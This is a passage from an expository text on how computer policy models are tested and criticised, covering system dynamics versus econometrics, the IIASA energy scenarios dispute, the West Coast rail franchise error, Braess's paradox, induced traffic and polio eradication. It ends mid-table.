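Forrester's critics and supporters agreed that his models needed checking but disagreed about what counted as a check. Many critics applied the standards of econometrics, which uses statistics to measure economic relationships from past records. An econometrician expects a modeller to estimate each number from data and compare the model's forecasts with what happened. A system dynamicist asks whether each relationship is plausible and whether the model reproduces the general pattern of the problem it addresses, such as growth followed by stagnation. This difference led to the deadlock between HUD's committee and the MIT group over Lowell.

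### Two kinds of evidence

Donella Meadows, lead author of *The Limits to Growth*, described each side's assumptions in *The Unavoidable A Priori* and warned readers that her own training would bias the account. She estimated that econometricians spend about 5 per cent of their time deciding what affects what and 95 per cent measuring how strongly, while system dynamicists do the reverse.

Econometricians and system dynamicists start from different questions. If a government stops controlling the price of natural gas, an econometrician wants to know where the price will settle, while a system dynamicist wants to know how the change will affect the depletion of reserves over decades. Answering the first question requires accurate numbers. For the second, numbers fitted to past data may mislead because prices and reserves may move far outside the range of that data.

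Econometricians and system dynamicists also use some of the same words differently, such as "sensitive". A system dynamicist calls a model sensitive only if changing a number in it changes the kind of behaviour it predicts, for example from growth to decline. If the change only moved predicted growth from 6.4 to 7.0 per cent a year, a system dynamicist would call the model insensitive. An econometrician's client may care about that difference, because the faster rate makes the economy about 6 per cent larger after ten years, and a finance minister planning a budget could badly misunderstand what "insensitive" means here.

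Meadows reprints a 1962 exchange between Forrester and two mathematical economists, Howard and Holt. Howard asked why Forrester could not compare a model's predicted sales with a company's actual sales. Forrester answered that two identical models with different random disturbances soon drift apart, so nobody can predict sales on a given day. He said a modeller could still predict whether a new policy would make the company more stable. Howard objected that two people could look at the same curve from a model and disagree about whether it resembled the real one. Holt found it odd that Forrester would put a number on something as vague as integrity when he built a model but refused numerical tests of the result.

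Forrester was right about dates, but Howard's problem can be solved. If a company's stocks rise and fall every 18 months or so, a modeller can compare the length and size of the swings with those in the model, even if the peaks never coincide. Barlas (1994), in *Model Validation in System Dynamics*, made tests of behaviour patterns one of the three main kinds of formal test.

There was a similar dispute over statistical tests. Mass and Senge, in *Alternative Tests for the Selection of Model Variables*, argued that a test on a single equation measures how useful the data are, not whether a variable matters. Suppose the invented town had no empty homes for 20 years. The council could not tell from its records whether empty homes attract people, yet that attraction drives the result once it builds 1,600 of them. Mass and Senge preferred to test how a variable affects the behaviour of the whole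 model. Even if this shows that the variable matters in the model, the council still needs evidence that it matters in the town.

Senge and his colleagues also tried ordinary regression, the standard statistical method, on artificial data from models whose parameters they knew. It worked well until they added measurement errors to the data. Peterson then found that a more sophisticated method worked despite such errors, which makes it hard to justify ignoring statistics altogether. Sommer (1981), in *Some Controversies on Predictive and Non-Predictive Validation Strategies for Dynamic, Socio-Economic Models*, sensibly proposed accepting statistical tests as one of several stages of validation.

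A good forecasting record might reflect the forecaster's skill and be poor evidence of the model's validity. Sterman (1985) reports in *A Skeptic's Guide to Computer Models* that the leading American forecasting firms routinely adjusted results that looked wrong to them. The head of one firm, Data Resources, described its forecasts as 60 per cent model and 40 per cent judgement. When a congressional committee arranged for the unadjusted models to be run with a fixed money supply, that firm's model put the interest rate at 34 per cent after ten years, which the firm's own forecasters had adjusted to 7 per cent. Sterman worked in Forrester's field and had no incentive to favour econometrics, but the result of the committee's experiment does not depend on his opinion.

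Meadows expected both methods to survive, one for short-term prediction and the other for long-term perspective. Housing policy needs both, because Lowell's council had to think decades ahead, but the advice also depended on how many people would move for a cheap home, the kind of number econometricians can estimate.

### What each test can find

In 1980 Forrester and Peter Senge proposed 17 tests of a system dynamics model's structure, behaviour and policy implications. *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the US, used their list as a starting point for testing infrastructure models. Barlas ordered the main tests so that structure is checked before any comparison with history. This order makes sense because a badly built model can still match the past.

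To test a model's **structure**, the tester checks whether everything in it corresponds to something real and agrees with what people know about that thing. That is how Jarzynka found the apparent double counting in Forrester's migration formula. This check is much less useful for judging how strong an effect is. Few people would deny that empty homes attract newcomers, but the advice about the invented town depended on how strongly they attract them.

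An extreme-conditions test feeds a model values so unusual that everyone knows roughly what should happen. Sterman gives an econometric example from 1979, when analysts used the Data Resources model to find what oil price would halve American consumption and so end imports. In the model, a 10 per cent rise in price cut demand by only 2 per cent, so halving demand took about 34 successive rises. The resulting price was $800 a barrel, at which the remaining oil would have cost more than the country's entire output for the year.

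The same test would have exposed the programmer's plus sign, which made unemployed workers attract newcomers. With the number of jobs set to zero, 2,250 people would move to the town in the first year, even though 10,000 people there already had no work. Removing all the workers would expose the assumption about jobs, since 9,000 jobs would remain in a town where nobody lived. But the council could not use the test to find out how many jobs a newcomer brings, because common sense is clear only at the extremes.

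Comparing a model's behaviour with history can reveal a missing feedback loop or a wrong delay, for example when the model shows only growth for a city that stagnated for decades. The comparison cannot distinguish between two explanations that produce the same curve, which was the difficulty in Lowell. It can also miss errors that cancel out, as the errors in births and deaths partly did in World3.

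In a **changed-boundary test**, the tester adds something the modeller left out and sees whether the recommendation changes. George Richardson's 2022 note *What Jay Didn't Tell Us* defends Forrester's decision to leave out suburbs. The simulated city decayed even without suburbs in the model, which drew attention to policies the city controlled. This shows that internal causes could be enough to produce decay, but not that they caused it in Boston or Detroit.

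After critics complained, Schroeder added a suburb to the model. He reported in 1975 that the suburb's interaction with the city mostly worsened the city's difficulties, and Richardson says Forrester's conclusions held. Hester's study of urban growth had led him to the opposite view. The result of a boundary test depends on what the tester adds and how, and the test can't cover factors the tester hasn't thought of.

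The tests of policy matter most to an official, who wants to know whether the recommendation would still hold if the model contained a mistake. Modellers often say that the levels they predict are uncertain but that their estimate of the difference a policy makes is reliable. The demographer Nathan Keyfitz (1977), in *Understanding World Models*, a paper for the research institute IIASA, replied that differences vary just as much as levels. In the invented town, the effect of the 1,600 homes ranged from raising unemployment by 6.7 percentage points to lowering it by 1.4, depending on the assumptions.

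### Forrester's unpublished rule

Richardson also sums up one of Forrester's habits as "Don't publish sensitivity tests," though he concedes that Forrester would probably never have said this, because Forrester considered such tests important. Forrester described the tests as events. When he cut resource use in World2, he told readers that technology might have reduced the need for scarce materials, or that the original estimate of use might have been wrong, rather than calling the change a parameter test. Richardson recommends this practice because most readers care about the world and not about parameters, but he would give technical readers full results, preferably in an appendix.

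This is good advice about writing, but it leaves readers less able to judge a model. A new technology or a birth-control programme makes a good story, but there is no obvious story to tell about getting the uncertain curve linking pollution to deaths wrong. Readers who see only scenarios learn which policies interested the author, but may never learn which guesses the conclusion depended on.

### Whether anyone can verify a model

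In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994), Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz argued that nobody can prove that a model of a natural system is true. These systems are open to influences from outside the model, and scientists can observe only part of them. Different models can also produce the same results.

Oreskes and colleagues also make a logical argument. Suppose a model of a river predicts that the water will rise on Tuesday, and it does. Concluding that the model is correct would be the fallacy of affirming the consequent, because the river could have risen for some other reason. A successful prediction only partly supports a model. They concluded that people can judge models only relative to one another, and that models are mainly useful for guiding further thought. The argument applies at least as strongly to models of cities,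 where people may also change their behaviour after hearing a forecast.

Modellers have never agreed on what to call the alternative to proof. Rykiel (1996), writing about ecology, cites some authors who considered validation essential, some who considered it impossible, and some who thought one could only show that a model was invalid. In *Groping in the Dark*, Meadows, Richardson and Bruckmann (1982) report from a conference that the builders of the main global models agreed not to expect precise predictions from models of society, but did not agree on how to test the models.

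The usual reply to Oreskes is that a model can be useful without being true. For example, an underground railway map shows most distances incorrectly, but passengers can still use it to reach the right station. Meadows writes that system dynamicists ask whether a model represents the real system well enough to answer the question it was designed for. Sterman (1983), in *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models*, adds that confidence has to come from many kinds of test, since no single one is enough.

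The reply works well for the map because a passenger who ends up in the wrong place finds out the same day. In 1969 nobody could find out whether Forrester's model was fit for choosing policies for the next 50 years, so people had to judge it by how plausible its structure seemed, which was what they disagreed about.

Modellers can also change a model's stated purpose when it becomes inconvenient. A modeller who has used a model to recommend a 40 per cent cut in investment may tell people who question its numbers that it exists only to improve understanding. Officials could prevent this by agreeing on a purpose before they see any results. If the purpose were "Rank these two housing programmes by unemployment after five years", someone could later check whether the model had met it.

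### Treating a large model as a black box

Keyfitz thought that documentation alone would not help outsiders much. One world model came with five volumes of mostly clear explanation, and he expected readers to feel overwhelmed before finishing the first. They could not tell which pages affected the results. He proposed two other ways to understand a model.

One way to test a complex model was to check parts of it against calculations simple enough for anyone to follow. Demographers' projections of world population used thousands of numbers, but Keyfitz took the 1975 population of 4.0 billion, let it grow by 1.8 per cent a year, and got 6.2 billion for 2000, the same as the latest United Nations figure. He thought this was too high because growth would slow. If the growth rate fell in a straight line to zero by 2050, the population would be 5.8 billion in 2000 and level off at 7.9 billion.

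The population in 2000 was about 6.1 billion, and it has kept growing since, passing 8 billion. The cruder of his two calculations came closer, but readers can easily see that the other was wrong because growth slowed less than he assumed. Few could trace an error as easily in a model with thousands of numbers.

His second proposal treats the model as a black box, whose contents the user ignores. The user runs it with a low and a high value of each input, records how much each output changes, and keeps only the inputs that make a real difference. A simplified model with just those inputs should give nearly the same results as the full one. If it doesn't, the user puts some inputs back. Applied to the invented town after the council builds its 1,600 homes, the procedure gives these results:

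| Input | Low and high values | Unemployment after one year | Unemployment where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers each year, as a share of the gap in scores | An eighth; a half | 11.8%; 16.7% | 16.7%; 16.7% |
| Weight of an empty home | 0.1; 1 | 10.4%; 13.5% | 11.3%; 16.7% |
| Jobs each newcomer brings | 0; 1 | 13.5%; 9.6% | 16.7%; 8.6% |

The speed of migration matters most in the first year and not at all in the long run, so a council concerned with the long run can ignore it and spend its money researching jobs.

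Changing one input at a time can mislead, because the effect of one input can depend on the value of another. For example, if each newcomer brings a job, unemployment settles at 8.6 per cent whether an empty home counts fully or only a tenth as much. Testing every combination takes eight runs for three inputs with two values each, but more than a million for 20 such inputs. That many runs were impractical for most models in 1977, though Heath and colleagues have since run World3 a million times.

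Sometimes the dominant assumption is a formula. Keyfitz describes an analysis by Arthur and McNicoll of TEMPO, a model that found slower population growth raised income per person in all 19 countries it covered. TEMPO calculated output with a standard formula:

output = technology × labour^α × capital^(1 − α)

Dividing by labour gives output per worker:

output per worker = technology × (capital ÷ labour)^(1 − α)

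With α at about 0.75, a typical value, increasing the number of workers by 10 per cent without adding capital reduces output per worker by about 2.4 per cent. Because the formula gives this result for any country, the agreement across 19 countries came largely from using the same equation 19 times and was weaker evidence than it appeared.

### Questions for people who cannot run the model

Sterman wrote a list of questions for people who have to use a model's results. They ask:

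- what problem the model addresses, and over what period
- what the modeller calculated, supplied from outside or left out
- whether people in the model behave like real people, with limited information and motives other than money
- whether the model includes delays and bottlenecks
- whether it still behaves sensibly with extreme inputs
- whether plausible changes in its assumptions alter the advice
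- whether others can reproduce the results, or the modeller adjusted them
- whether the public can read the documentation

He also warned against anyone who offers to model a whole society instead of a problem. Such a model has no criterion for what to leave out, so it grows until nobody can examine its assumptions.

An official can ask these questions without knowing any mathematics, but usually has to take the modeller's word on extreme inputs and changed assumptions. The list also reflects its author's side of the dispute. It includes questions about feedback and delays, but omits whether anyone estimated the numbers from data, whether earlier forecasts came true, and who decided what counts as success. Sterman raises that last question about models that search for the best policy, where the modeller has to write the objective into the program. The question is just as important for *Urban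 Dynamics*, where Forrester applied his objective when he read the results.

### Nine policy models under examination

In their 1985 book *The Electronic Oracle*, Meadows and Jennifer Robinson looked at how modellers worked in practice. They asked whether each of nine models of national development and resources, including TEMPO, delivered the supposed advantages of computer models over unaided thought, such as rigour, openness and ease of testing.

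Only four of the nine teams had published their equations, and probably only two models were simple enough for anyone to check thoroughly for mechanical mistakes. Meadows and her colleagues had once mistyped a decimal point in a model of about 200 equations, which made its output wobble. For several months they attributed the wobbles to the model's assumptions, until an outside critic found the error. The larger models in the survey had far more places where such an error could go unnoticed.

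Eight of the nine models matched history to some extent, but their builders seemed to take little confidence from that. The most thorough tests were in two doctoral theses, which led Meadows and Robinson to remark that universities held students to higher standards than professionals. Modellers tended to test policies in only one direction, trying faster technical change but not slower, and more fertiliser but not less.

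The worst-tested model was built by the organisation Resources for the Future for a US presidential commission on population. It divided the economy into 185 industries, and its builders had a year to finish it. A run cost $56 in 1972 and could take more than a day to interpret, so changing each number in just one of the model's many sets of 185, one at a time, would have taken about six months. The team ran no sensitivity tests and could not later repeat its own runs.

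This model projected that, with high growth, the United States would use two-thirds of the world's known copper reserves between 1968 and 2020. The team still concluded that shortages would not seriously threaten living standards, because higher prices would bring in new supplies and substitutes. That was reasonable, since companies look for more copper when the price rises. But the conclusion was the team's own judgement, which the commission could have obtained without a 185-industry model.

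Some modellers did learn from surprising results. Picardi, a doctoral student at MIT, modelled nomads and their herds in the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara. He probably expected to find fairly simple policies that would permanently help the nomads, but found that existing aid programmes were making things worse. Meadows and Robinson praised his model as clear and well tested, though they admitted it may have seemed clear partly because they shared his system dynamics approach.

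Good documentation and testing had little to do with whether anyone used a model. Clients dropped the three models with the longest time horizons. One of those clients was the American aid agency that paid for Picardi's study, and one of its officials called the preliminary report useless. The three models that clients used roughly as intended had narrow aims and short horizons. One was a model of Mexican farming that helped the World Bank choose between lining canals and drilling wells. Its builders tested it very little and never documented it adequately, but they used the bank's usual standard of profitability to evaluate investments.

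## The IIASA energy study and the search for hidden assumptions

One way to find out what a large model contributes is to try to reproduce its results without it. Keyfitz recommended such simple cross-checks in his 1977 paper for IIASA, the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna. In 1983 Bill Keepin, a researcher at the institute, tried this on IIASA's own study of the world's energy supply. He used a hand calculator and got nearly the same answers as the computer.

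### Fifty years of energy supply

The study began in 1973, lasted over seven years and involved more than 140 scientists from 20 countries. Its leader, Wolf Hafele, had earlier run West Germany's project to develop the fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. The results came out in 1981 as a two-volume book. McDonald's *Energy in a Finite World* (1981) is a short summary for a wide readership.

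The team divided the world into seven regions and used three linked models. The first projected energy demand up to 2030 from assumptions about population, economic growth and ways of life. The second, called MESSAGE, worked out the cheapest way to meet that demand. The third calculated how much investment, labour and material this would take.

MESSAGE used linear programming, which finds the lowest cost (or the best value of some other objective) within a set of limits. Forrester's models had no built-in objective, but the difference hardly matters to an official. Each MESSAGE run needed about 1,600 limits and 2,600 other variables, and nobody outside the team could easily tell which of them had determined the result.

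The team published two scenarios, one with high economic growth and one with low. World energy use rose from 8.2 terawatt-years in 1975 to 35.7 in 2030 in the high scenario and 22.4 in the low one. (A terawatt-year is the energy in about 1.1 billion tonnes of coal.) Nuclear power supplied about 23 per cent of the total in both. Coal use grew as much as fivefold, and more than half of the coal mined in 2030 went to make liquid fuel. Keepin calculated that the nuclear share would require finishing a large power station every 3.5 days for 50 years in the high scenario, and every 5.7 days in the low one.

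McDonald told readers that the scenarios were not predictions. But the full report said the scenarios "allow for no escape", and Hafele presented the nuclear share as a robust finding in articles and speeches.

### What the hand calculator reproduced

*A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios* (Keepin, 1983) concentrates on the region made up mainly of Western Europe, Japan, Australia and South Africa. Keepin accepted the study's figures for electricity and liquid fuel demand and examined only how the region would meet that demand. He used the cheapest source up to its limit, then the next cheapest, and so on.

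He barely needed the rule for coal. The team had capped the region's coal output in the model at 550 gigawatt-years in 1980, 725 in 1995 and 1,000 from 2015. In the high scenario, the region mined exactly those amounts. Oil, gas and uranium matched almost as well. His electricity figures agreed with the model's until about 2010, when a penalty for leaving coal plants idle began to slow the model's switch to nuclear power.

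The limits on new power stations mostly came from a formula:

largest yearly addition = γ × largest yearly addition five years earlier + g

For an advanced type of coal plant in North America, the team set γ at 2 and g at 2 gigawatts, starting in 1995. The limit then rose from 2 to 6, 14, 30 and so on, reaching 510 gigawatts a year by 2030. The same formula, with different numbers, limited the growth of breeders. Once breeders were cheaper than the alternatives, their modeled growth matched the limit the team had entered.

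For example, an imaginary country needs 100 units of electricity. It can get at most 10 units from hydropower at $85 per kilowatt-year, 40 from ordinary reactors at $136, 30 from breeder reactors at $143 and 50 from coal at $152. These costs come from the study.

| | Hydro | Ordinary reactors | Breeders | Coal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The study's costs | 10 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Nuclear costs 16% higher | 10 | 40 | 0 | 50 |
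| The same, with the coal limit raised to 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 90 |

In the first row, three of the four answers are limits entered as inputs, and the fourth is what remains. If nuclear costs rise by 16 per cent, coal becomes cheaper than both kinds of reactor, and the limit on coal then determines how much nuclear power remains.

Doubling every cost would leave the table unchanged, because the sources would stay in the same order. The study's published test of electricity costs doubled them all, and the team reported that demand for electricity fell by only 8 per cent. That result is irrelevant to whether breeders or coal would supply the electricity.

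### A two per cent advantage

The scenarios included breeder reactors because of a rise in the price of uranium. In the region Keepin studied most closely, cheap uranium ran out around 2005 and the price jumped from $66 to $110 a kilogram. This raised the cost of electricity from ordinary reactors from $136 to $146, just above the $143 assumed for breeders. From then on the model built breeders as fast as its limits allowed, although they were only about 2 per cent cheaper. Nobody in 1980 could have known the relative cost of two reactor types 25 years ahead to within 2 per cent, particularly as one of them was not yet in commercial use.

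The timing depended on how much cheap uranium the team assumed. For Latin America, it put 1.6 per cent of all available uranium in the cheap category. Keepin calculated that, in the low scenario, raising the share to 8.7 per cent would delay breeders until after 2030.

IIASA researchers had encountered this problem before. A 1975 report on an earlier version of the model found that a technology's share of the energy supply could range from nothing to over 70 per cent as costs varied. Keepin found no mention of that result in the later publications.

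He published the work in Policy Sciences as *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios* (Keepin, 1984). Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science who was also at IIASA, wrote a companion study of how the institute had produced and presented the scenarios. The two summarised their case in Nature the same year.

### The team's reply

Hafele and his colleague Hans-Holger Rogner replied to Keepin in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios? A Rebuttal* (Hafele and Rogner, 1984). Their best point was that Keepin's main text made a large change in his most striking example look trivial. He had written that in North America's low scenario, a 16 per cent rise in nuclear costs would eliminate nuclear power by 2030 if the limit on coal mining also rose by 7 per cent. But the 7 per cent was an average over 50 years. Nearly all the extra coal came at the end, and in 2030 the limit had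 to rise by almost 40 per cent. Keepin had given the yearly figures in an appendix.

Hafele and Rogner then reran MESSAGE themselves, which took five minutes.

| Electricity in North America, 2030 (gigawatt-years) | Ordinary reactors | Breeders | All nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original low scenario | 190 | 301 | 491 |
| Nuclear costs 16% higher, coal limit 7% higher | 123 | 37 | 160 |
| Nuclear costs 16% higher, coal limit about 40% higher by 2030 | – | – | 17 |

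Nuclear power does survive in the second row, which the team offered as proof, but it falls by two-thirds and breeders fall by almost nine-tenths. Keepin overstated how easily nuclear power would disappear, yet even in the team's own run a modest change in costs transforms the result. A 16 per cent error in nuclear costs was also quite possible. According to Keepin, by 1982 the real cost of both nuclear and coal-fired electricity had more than doubled from the study's figures, and in most countries the cost of nuclear plants was rising faster than that of coal plants.

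Hafele and Rogner responded to the hand calculations by saying that "there is nothing easier than a solved problem", because someone first had to work out the limits. For instance, the team had to stop the model from treating Australian coal as if it were in Europe, and to allow for how much coal the harbours could handle. Hafele and Rogner saw the models as a way to keep many such judgements consistent, and said that sudden switches between technologies were a familiar feature of linear programming.

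This is a reasonable account of what the models were for, but accepting it means accepting most of Keepin's case. If the real work went into setting the limits, readers needed the evidence for them. The full report gave little, and called some of the figures "guesstimates". Hafele and Rogner also defended the breeder by arguing that ordinary reactors would exhaust the available uranium by about 2020 or 2030 anyway. An official could have questioned that argument by asking a geologist, but it was much harder to question when presented as the least-cost solution for seven world regions.

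They also denied having claimed that the three models formed a closed loop, in which each model's results are used to correct the others until all three agree. The full report did say that one link was missing, but McDonald's summary printed a diagram of the loop and said that consistency "required several iterations of the model set". Hafele, in *Need for Nuclear Power Worldwide*, described the set as "highly iterative". According to Keepin, only the first two models exchanged results, and they settled details such as the share of gas in heating. Nothing in the loop checked whether the world had enough capital or labour for the power stations.

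Finally, Hafele and Rogner attributed the dispute to the old quarrel between supporters of large power stations and supporters of small-scale energy. Keepin said he took no side in it. Even if he had, his motive would not affect the arithmetic, just as Hafele's background in breeder reactors does not make the uranium argument wrong.

Schrattenholzer, a former member of the team, reviewed the projections in *The IIASA Scenarios of 1981 Compared with the IEW Results of 1992* (1992). World energy use up to 1990 had stayed close to the low scenario. The biggest miss was nuclear power, where the low scenario's nuclear figure for 2020 was at least three times the typical projection energy analysts were making by 1992. MESSAGE deserves little credit for the accurate total, which came mainly from assumptions about growth and demand, because the model was used to select the mix of fuels. Schrattenholzer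 adds that a much simpler model within the same study, which tracked how fuels had replaced one another since the nineteenth century, had shown that nuclear power's early growth was faster than anything in the record, but the team did not heed this warning.

### Why publication was not enough

Kadanoff had shown that Forrester's advice on cities followed from his goals. In the IIASA study the goal, low cost, was uncontroversial, and the conclusions came from the limits and from small differences in cost. People at IIASA had decided both by judgement, and the computer's output restated those judgements as what Hafele called the "factual basis" of the energy problem. This need not involve any dishonesty, because a team that has spent years on a model can easily come to regard its output as a discovery.

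IIASA published the models' inputs in a 570-page volume, and Hafele and Rogner pointed out that Keepin could not have done his work without it. Dennis Meadows, who had led the World3 team, criticised the same models in 1981, before the volume was available, and did not find what Keepin found. Publication helped, but it took a specialist inside the institute, with access to the computer files, to make use of it.

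The volume also contained errors. In the low scenario for South Asia and most of Africa, breeders spread even though cheap uranium never ran out. Using the published costs, Keepin found a plan without breeders that cost $119.2 billion, compared with $120.4 billion for the plan with them. The discrepancy arose because the computer's input file priced new coal plants at $360 per kilowatt for the first 25 years, instead of the published $550. Cheap coal plants held back ordinary reactors early on. When the discount ended, ordinary reactors could not expand fast enough under the growth formula, so breeders filled the gap. Readers could not have worked this out from the published tables.

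### Auditing the assumptions

Sensitivity analysis would have caught the 2 per cent advantage. It would not have raised the question of why the study looked at energy in this way to begin with. Andrea Saltelli and colleagues proposed a broader check, sensitivity auditing, in a 2013 paper called *What do I make of your latinorum?* The title comes from Manzoni's novel *The Betrothed*, in which a young man suspects a priest of using Latin to confuse him. Their rules tell an auditor to ask:

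- whether the model is there to inform a decision or to impress people
- which assumptions it contains, including ones its authors no longer notice
- whether anyone has made the uncertainty look smaller or larger than it is
- whether the authors looked for the sensitive assumptions before their critics did
- whether outsiders can follow the work
- whether the model answers the right question, and whose view of the problem it leaves out

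The IIASA study focused mostly on how to supply a large rise in energy demand. It included a case in which world energy use only doubled by 2030, but treated it as a variation and analyzed it less. Schrattenholzer later thought this case had deserved as much attention as the high scenario. The team could also have limited pollution in MESSAGE, but left those limits switched off. Keepin suspected that with them on, the model would have had no solution for some regions.

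This kind of audit depends heavily on the auditor, who also has interests and a view of the problem. Anyone with the program could settle the argument about coal limits in five minutes, but rerunning it couldn't confirm an answer to the questions about framing. An auditor who finds a suspicious motive still has to show that it changed a number or excluded an option.

### The rail franchise and the Aqua Book

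The British government made a simpler error in 2012. That August, the Department for Transport chose FirstGroup to replace Virgin as the train operator on the West Coast main line. Bidders had promised payments many years ahead, so the department required each to guarantee a loan in case its forecasts were too optimistic. Officials calculated the size of the loans with a model built for another purpose, and they mistook its constant-price figures for sums that included inflation. At 2.5 per cent inflation over 15 years, that mistake would reduce a guarantee that should be £145 million to £100 million. Officials also departed from the model's results in ways the bidders had no reason to expect. Virgin went to court, and in October the government cancelled the competition. It expected to repay the four bidders about £40 million.

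The Treasury then reviewed the models that departments relied on and judged several hundred of them critical to government business. In March 2015 it published the Aqua Book, its guidance on producing sound analysis. The Aqua Book divides responsibility for the quality of an analysis among the person who commissions it, the analyst who does it and a separate assurer who checks it. It distinguishes checking that a model works as intended from checking that it suits the decision. It also asks analysts to tell decision-makers how uncertain the results are and to match the amount of checking to what is at stake.

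These rules suit the rail case, where an independent checker would probably have noticed the mixed-up prices. They would have helped less with the IIASA study, because MESSAGE worked as intended. The useful safeguard there is the commissioner's duty to understand the main assumptions. That works only if the commissioner wants to understand them, and a minister who already favours nuclear power has little reason to ask why the model's results favour it.

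There is little evidence that the rules work. In 2022 the National Audit Office examined financial modelling across government and found progress since the franchise failure, but also uneven quality checks and weak analysis of uncertainty. An audit like that can show whether departments follow the guidance. To find out whether the guidance improves their decisions, researchers would have to compare forecasts with outcomes, both for models that had gone through the checks and for models that had not.

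## Surprising advice that could be checked: road building and polio

Forrester's city model, World3 and the IIASA scenarios are well known because people argued about them, so they are a poor guide to how often surprising advice is right. Research on roads and polio produced claims that sounded just as odd but were easier to check. A new road can lengthen every driver's trip. Cities that add motorway lanes tend to get enough extra traffic to fill them. And governments that cut back on vaccination when polio has almost gone may eventually spend more than if they had kept it up.

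### A road that lengthens every trip

The German mathematician Dietrich Braess described the first effect in a 1968 paper, which Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger (2005) translated into English as *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning*. Readers can check a version with round numbers using only arithmetic.

Each morning 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, some through town A and the rest through town B. The road from Start to A is narrow and takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it. The road from A to End is wide and always takes 45 minutes. On the other route, the wide road comes first, taking 45 minutes from Start to B, and the narrow road from B to End takes T/100 minutes. If 2,000 drivers take each route, every trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes, and no driver can save time by switching.

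The council then opens a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. The first driver to go from Start to A to B to End uses both narrow roads and arrives in about 40 minutes. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, a narrow road takes 40 minutes, compared with 45 for a wide one, so each driver prefers the narrow roads whatever the others do. Everyone ends up using both narrow roads, and the trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who went back to an old route would need 85.

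The result depends on how many people are driving:

| Drivers | Trip without the link (minutes) | Trip with the link (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 55 | 40 |
| 3,000 | 60 | 60 |
| 4,000 | 65 | 80 |
| 4,500 | 67.5 | 90 |
| 6,000 | 75 | 90 |
| 9,000 | 90 | 90 |

The link helps when traffic is light and does harm between 3,000 and 9,000 drivers. At 9,000 nobody has a reason to use it.

This result assumes that the same number of people travel whether or not the link exists, that they know how long each route takes and choose the quickest one for themselves, and that traffic slows the narrow roads but not the wide ones. A link that took 20 minutes instead of being instant would still lengthen the 4,000 drivers' trip, to 70 minutes.

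The drivers also have no way to coordinate. If someone could send 500 of the 4,000 across the free link and divide the rest evenly between the old routes, the average trip would fall slightly, to 64.7 minutes. *A Paradox on Traffic Networks*, Braess's own page at Ruhr University Bochum, distinguishes such an optimum from the equilibrium drivers reach on their own, and calls the effect counterintuitive but "not a real paradox".

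Anyone can check the derivation in a few minutes, and a sceptic can name the exact assumption they reject. The derivation shows that the effect is possible, but not whether a particular road will cause it. In 1983 Steinberg and Zangwill concluded that, under their assumptions, a random new route is about as likely to cause it as not. In slides for a talk, Braess asked whether the mathematics matches the psychology of real drivers. Cities where traffic improved after a major road closed are weak evidence for the effect, because some drivers may have stopped making the trip.

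### Why new roads fill up

People often cite Braess's paradox to explain why new roads attract traffic. *Braess's paradox and generated traffic*, an article from the transport consultancy Veitch Lister, compares this confusion to mixing up apples and oranges. In the paradox, the same drivers make the same trips, but a new road makes all of those trips slower. New roads attract traffic by making driving easier, which leads people to drive more. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Can We Build Our Way Out of Urban Traffic Congestion?* calls this induced travel, meaning the increase in miles driven that results from added highway capacity.

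The usual measure is an elasticity, the percentage change in traffic divided by the percentage change in road space. If the elasticity is 1, a city that adds 10 per cent more lanes gets 10 per cent more traffic, and each lane is as busy as before. If it is 0.8, each lane carries about 2 per cent less traffic than before.

In *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, Duranton and Turner (2011) estimated the effect of road building on traffic in more than 200 American metropolitan areas, using records from 1983, 1993 and 2003. Comparing cities with one another could mislead, because planners build roads where they expect traffic to grow. Comparing each city with itself over time removes lasting differences such as hills or climate, but a boom may bring a city both more roads and more traffic in the same decade.

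Duranton and Turner therefore also used a 1947 plan for the interstate highways and maps of the 1898 railways and early explorers' routes, all much older than the traffic they studied. Cities on those routes tended to end up with more interstates, and the 1898 railways could not have been a response to traffic in 1993. If these cities also have more traffic, the roads are a likely cause. The method fails if the old routes affect modern traffic other than through the interstates. Railways helped some cities become large, for instance, so Duranton and Turner adjusted for population and geography.

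This last comparison put the elasticity of interstate traffic at 1.03, and the simpler ones gave roughly similar figures. Traffic on other major roads probably rose slightly less than proportionally. The extra driving came from existing residents, commercial vehicles and people moving to the city, and little of it was diverted from other roads. Duranton and Turner also found no evidence that public transport reduces driving, presumably because other drivers take the space left by people who switch to the bus.

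This study compared hundreds of places using several methods, each with different weaknesses, whereas Lowell had no comparison city. Duranton and Turner also made their data public, so doubters can rerun the analysis.

Later research mostly agrees. Hsu and Zhang (2014) found an elasticity somewhat above 1 for Japanese expressways. Garcia-López, Pasidis and Viladecans-Marsal (2022) confirmed the general result for 545 European cities, but found considerably less extra traffic in cities that charge for road use. They also found that expanding public transport reduced congestion, contrary to the American finding. The agreement on roads is better evidence than the agreement among TEMPO's 19 countries, because these researchers used separate data, whereas TEMPO's countries all shared one equation.

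A council still can't predict what one bypass will do from an average over whole metropolitan areas. The average also doesn't show that the road is a waste of money, since people make the extra trips because they want to. A council that wants shorter journeys will be disappointed by a new motorway, but the same traffic figures may satisfy one that wants more people and goods to get about.

### Why easing off can cost more

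Polio paralyses only about one in 200 of the unprotected people it infects, so it can spread widely before anyone notices. In 1988 governments set out to eradicate it by 2000 through the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), a partnership that includes the World Health Organization (WHO) and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). By late 2001 estimated annual cases had fallen from about 350,000 to 2,000, but the deadline had passed and money was short. Some people proposed switching to control, vaccinating enough to limit the disease without trying to end it.

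In *Eradication versus control for poliomyelitis*, Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens (2007) used a system dynamics model to compare the two strategies. A much simpler calculation shows the main idea. Suppose each infected person would infect six others if nobody were immune. If 80 per cent of people are immune, each infection leads to 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 more, and the disease spreads.

| Share of people immune | New infections from each infection | What 10,000 infections become after 20 rounds |
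|---|---|---|
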